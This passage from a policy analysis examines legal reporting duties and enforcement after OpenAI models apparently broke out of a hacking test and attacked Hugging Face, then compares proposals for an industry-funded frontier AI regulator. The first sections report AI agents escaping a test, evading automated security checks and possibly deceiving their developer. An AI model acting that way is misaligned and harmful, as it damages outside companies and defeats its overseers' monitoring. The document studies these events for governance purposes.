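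The most sensible reading is that a test stops being exempt when it reaches real systems. Otherwise a company would have to tell the AI Office when a released model harmed an outsider, but not when a stronger, unreleased model did the same harm. But a court would have to read this into the text. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The OpenAI models involved in the break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the research model. If Sol was already on the EU market, the case for reporting was stronger than it would be for an incident involving only unreleased models.

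### What the Commission did next

On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions and had not restricted or recalled any model.

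A recall was unlikely to come next, because the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to act. In that dialogue the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Binding commitments might achieve more than a recall against a company that had already paused some of its work, because they could stop it from quietly resuming. By early December, three months after Regnier's warning, the Commission had not announced any binding commitments.

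### Whether a report was due in California

SB 53 required OpenAI to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. That left only the clause on a model that deceives its developer. KQED concluded that the law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the clause element by element and found the answer "far from clear":

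1. **The model must deceive its developer to get round its controls or monitoring.** The agents might have been using every available means to finish their task without trying to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. The later finding that the agents evaded automated security checks makes deception easier to argue.
2. **The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and there is no sign that it meant to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED treats the whole test as exempt, but the exemption covers only the behaviour a test was designed to draw out.
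3. **The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

A company has to answer these questions before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help the state answer them. If a broader duty had required OpenAI to report the first escape, in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before its models reached Hugging Face. Even then, the state would not have learned much, because the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

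Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had other powers. His office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI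 a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, and it does not depend on whether a company broke its safety framework or missed a reporting deadline.

Other states used general powers too. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

### Whether a federal body could compel anything

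No federal law required OpenAI to report the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would have, but it was still a bill. Federal agencies could, however, use their ordinary powers to demand evidence. Hugging Face had reported a crime, but the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. A specialist at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing deliberately would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors would struggle to apply that law to OpenAI, because it generally requires intent and no employee appears to have intended the attack.

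The Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents. Duball reported on 2 October that the commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

The government's pledges contributed little. The voluntary review before release did not cover a research model that OpenAI was using only internally. The companies pledged in the White House Accord to make sure their models do not enter other systems in unintended ways, but they signed it on 29 September, after the break-ins.

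### Missing powers and unused ones

Some authorities could not have acted in time. The EU's AI Office could not compel answers until 2 August. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a test or a model, and probably did not entitle the state to a report. The federal government had no AI incident law to enforce. Legislators chose some of these limits when they drew California's reporting duty narrowly and delayed the EU's enforcement powers by a year.

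Others had the power to act and chose not to. OpenAI's executives could have improved monitoring when their employees asked. The on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, which might have spared Hugging Face altogether. From August, the Commission could have begun the process that leads to a binding order. It may have had good reason to collect evidence first, but by December a lack of legal authority no longer explained its caution.

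OpenAI itself made the quickest corrections. In August it paused some work on its models and delayed Astra. By the end of September it had also paused training of its most advanced model and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators and state attorneys general were asking questions at the time, so it is impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have done without their questions.

| Channel | Disclosure | Investigation | Correction | Penalty |
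|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework and voluntary steps | Public statement five days after Hugging Face's, full report 36 days later | Internal review, with a separate assessment by METR and Redwood Research | Paused some work and dropped a release | Not possible |
| Government pledges | A 2023 promise to share information about risks, with no deadline | Not possible | Controls agreed only after the break-ins | Not possible |
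| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office told about Hugging Face; no formal report on RubyGems | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, with answers under review in December | Possible since 2 August, but none ordered | Possible since 2 August, but none imposed |
| California's SB 53 | Report probably not required | Left to the Attorney General | No power to stop a model | Possible only for a breach of the Act |
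| State attorneys general under general law | Subpoenas from California and Alabama | California's began in September | Depends on the courts | California's lawsuit pending |
| US federal bodies | No duty to report | Trade commission inquiry reported | None ordered | None imposed |

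## Should frontier AI have an industry-funded regulator?

In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and proposed a permanent body to do this work.

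His model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that American securities dealers pay for and the SEC supervises. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested different models, one from aviation and one from nuclear inspection.

### What the company leaders propose

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models for up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. The body would update these tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write tests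 that developers had not seen, so that they could not train models to pass them.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis writes that this step "could quickly follow", but he does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Congress would also have to pass a law to make the tests mandatory.

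Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory testing now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he explains that Anthropic used to favour transparency laws such as SB 53 because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He thinks that has changed. Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

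Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He leaves open whether government staff would do the testing or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The choice matters because private testers who depend on developers for business might be tempted to be lenient, as Boeing's own employees might have been when the FAA relied on them to check the 737 MAX.

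Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. He, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had outlined the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), describing an authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also published a plan for American legislation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises this plan for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would assess it.

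The three ideas give different answers to the six questions. Where a proposal leaves something out, the table follows the institution it copies.

| Question | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The standards body, consulting developers at first | Congress and a federal agency | Member governments |
| Who must approve it? | A federal supervisor | Congress, for the main duties | Member governments |
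| Who can change it, and how will others know? | The body, perhaps every quarter | The agency, through public rulemaking | Member governments, by negotiation |
| Who checks compliance, and with what access? | The body and national laboratories, for up to 30 days before release | A public agency or authorised private testers, with compulsory tests | International inspectors |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing at first; later, no release in the US | The government blocks or reverses the release | Limits on deployment, if governments enforce them |
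| What happens to a company that refuses or leaves? | Nothing at first; later, it loses the US market | It cannot lawfully release the model | It depends on whether its country has joined |

Hassabis's body could start work without waiting for Congress, but until a law makes it compulsory, it would have no more power over a reluctant company than the voluntary government review that began in June. Altman's forum would be the slowest of the three to build, since countries would have to agree on it, but it is the only one that could inspect a laboratory in China.

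Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals both focus on model release, so they would have missed much of what went wrong this summer. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model it had not released. Amodei's proposal does include requirements for strong security and prompt incident reports. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) goes further and would require developers to test models before using them internally.

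### The administration's plan

Hassabis's idea had support inside the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. On 21 July, ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that President Trump had not yet seen the plan. It was still unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and exactly what the SEC would do.

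Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord followed, and by early December the administration had not announced a regulator under the SEC.

A weaker version may appear without any announcement. The accord encourages its signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted in October that the president's task force would give the six companies an "implicit green light" to form a self-regulatory organization. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, knows the FINRA model well from running the SEC, which can reject FINRA's rules and punish FINRA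 itself. Nobody would have those powers over the six companies' group.

The task force cannot fill that gap because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders have warned developers that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them, Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies can report hacks and other problems. A company that reports late may anger the president, but it will not have broken any task force rule, and the first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

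### Staff, money and independence

Supporters of an industry-funded regulator first argue that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that each one costs about $1 million a year, so a team of 150 would cost $150 million a year before computing costs. A public agency would have to persuade legislators to pay these civil servants far more than their bosses. FINRA avoids this problem by charging its members, and Thomas writes that its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's. Without industry funding, a regulator can end up small, like the EU's AI safety unit.

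An industry body can also change its rules quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports such a body mainly for this reason, although an article in the same newspaper a year earlier called these organisations opaque and unaccountable.

A newer argument concerns presidential control. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove them at will. Thomas argues that the board of a private non-profit would be outside the president's control, and so could be more independent than a nominally independent agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

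A president could still pressure the body through its supervisor, which in Thomas's design approves every rule and the annual budget and can veto new board members. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons for its decisions and would let courts review disputes. These safeguards would help against an arbitrary order, but not much if the supervisor lost interest in safety and stopped asking for new rules.

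An industry can fund a regulator without governing it. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Compulsory fees fund the board and it can offer high salaries, but the SEC appoints its five members and only two of them may be accountants. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same pay and flexibility, but says it never does. The accounting board falls between an ordinary regulator and a board on which developers hold nearly half the seats, and it seems a better way to solve the pay problem than the latter.

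Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, proposed a similar division of labour for digital platforms in a 2020 paper with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. Industry would help draft codes of conduct, and a new public agency would approve and enforce them. This is full co-regulation, and it uses companies' knowledge without giving them the final decision. Congress would still need to pay for staff who understand the technology.

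### Paying for your own examiner

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the way credit ratings were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bonds paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to bonds that later collapsed.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is only partly fair. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Securities dealers have to belong to FINRA and have no rival body to join. An AI body with compulsory fees would have the same protection, whereas a voluntary one would be closer to a rating agency. If six companies funded a voluntary body equally, a dissatisfied member could cut its budget by about 17 percent by leaving.

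Nguyen and colleagues would split the work to reduce the conflict further. Funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, while companies would pay for the shared testing equipment. Separate public-interest organisations would run the tests, perhaps with the research organisation RAND covering national security and a civil liberties group covering rights. Companies would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

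Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, and the law would set upper and lower limits on the charge. No single developer could then threaten to cut off the money. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power and also develop AI models, so they would keep some influence over a regulator that depended on their money.

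Who controls the board probably matters more than who funds the regulator. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA's 12 public governors outnumber its 10 from the industry. That is sensible, but a new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members as well as a majority of the existing independent members. Thomas wants this rule so that developers will respect the people who judge them. It would also let developers block anyone they expected to be difficult, and over the years the independent seats might fill with people who had never displeased a developer.

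#### What the examiners would certify

Even a fully independent tester would struggle to assess frontier models, because the science of testing them is unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models outgrow benchmarks and change after testing. They recommend that the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, rather than a particular model at one point in time, and that it acknowledge how uncertain its early findings are.

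Certifying procedures makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks, but the chemical industry's auditors did the same, with no discernible effect on emissions. An AI body could avoid that result only if it measured what models do, such as how often they get past their safeguards, and withdrew a developer's certificate when the results were bad.

Secrecy is another difficulty that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing simple ratings, giving detailed results to the developer and classifying the most dangerous details. The public would then know that a model had passed, but not always why, and would have to trust those who had seen the full results.

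### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI equivalent might have a dozen, and the accord has six. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026) that a self-regulatory organization can be one part of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

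Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, where a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide for years. Thomas also argues that any newcomer able to afford the billions of dollars of computing power a frontier model requires can afford to comply with safety rules.

The first reply is good on accidents but weaker on rules that would cost every member money, because a dozen companies can also agree more easily on weak rules. Nasdaq's dealers kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices for years, even though there were many more of them and they had far less formal contact. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. This is a strong remedy, but it works only if the supervisor notices that a rule is missing.

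The second reply leaves out rules that cost little to follow but still hurt a rival. Hassabis would apply the tests to models whose weights anyone can download, and most of the companies likely to control the body sell access to closed models. These companies might sincerely believe that open models are more dangerous, but they would also gain customers from rules that kept those models off the market. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board. Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the members, write the rules for open models and decide which developers count as frontier developers. Thomas's version is safer, because an industry body should not choose the burdens on its members' competitors.

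The problem is sharper for foreign companies. Under Thomas's plan, they would have to meet the American rules but could not vote on them, because Congress would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company help test an American model's hacking abilities. Most countries treat foreign products this way, but European governments may not accept a certificate from a body that American companies pay for and largely run. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. In October, Nguyen made a more modest proposal for a group formed by the six companies. Hospitals, banks and public-interest organisations would become a second class of members, with a right to complain to a government overseer if the companies ignored their advice.

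### What only Congress can supply

The administration could encourage the creation of an AI body but could not give that body FINRA's powers by executive order. FINRA can expel a dealer from the industry because a statute requires dealers to belong. An AI body would need a similar law, which would also have to name a government supervisor, because courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. The Alpine Securities ruling suggests that judges would expect real supervision.

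The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor. It has more experience than anyone in supervising self-regulatory organizations, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that already tests models before release. Commerce traditionally promotes business, which is a drawback, but the center's staff would understand the test results.

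Until Congress acts, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. The threat of losing government contracts would make this arrangement stronger than the accord, but a company with enough private customers could still refuse to follow the standards.

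### Limits that developers set for one another

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a form of collective self-regulation that needs no regulator. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time, and no developer would pass a limit without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

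OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of 16 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute, and researchers have used it for decades.

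Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without much changing how well it predicts text. A developer could therefore build a more dangerous model while staying within the limit.

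American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Even with a better measure, a promise by the leading developers not to sell anything above a certain quality would look a lot like such an agreement. The developers would struggle to defend it by arguing that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

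Developers could argue that they were setting a safety standard and would lift each limit once safeguards were ready, and a court might accept that. But customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, and a friendly administration cannot stop them from suing. Hassabis's standards body would face the same antitrust question if it coordinated a slowdown without a law authorizing it. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety, and he thinks an agreement under the Defense Production Act could provide a temporary one.

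The agreement would also have no means of enforcement. Suppose four developers accept a limit and one of them passes it six months later, saying that its safeguards are adequate. The others can criticise the decision or pass the limit themselves, and they lose customers every week they wait. They would probably not wait long, since in February Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause merely because it feared this situation. Published figures like Kaplan's would make cheating easier to spot if someone other than the developer could check them. Punishing it would require a body that every developer had to join, and the companies cannot create that part of the FINRA model themselves.
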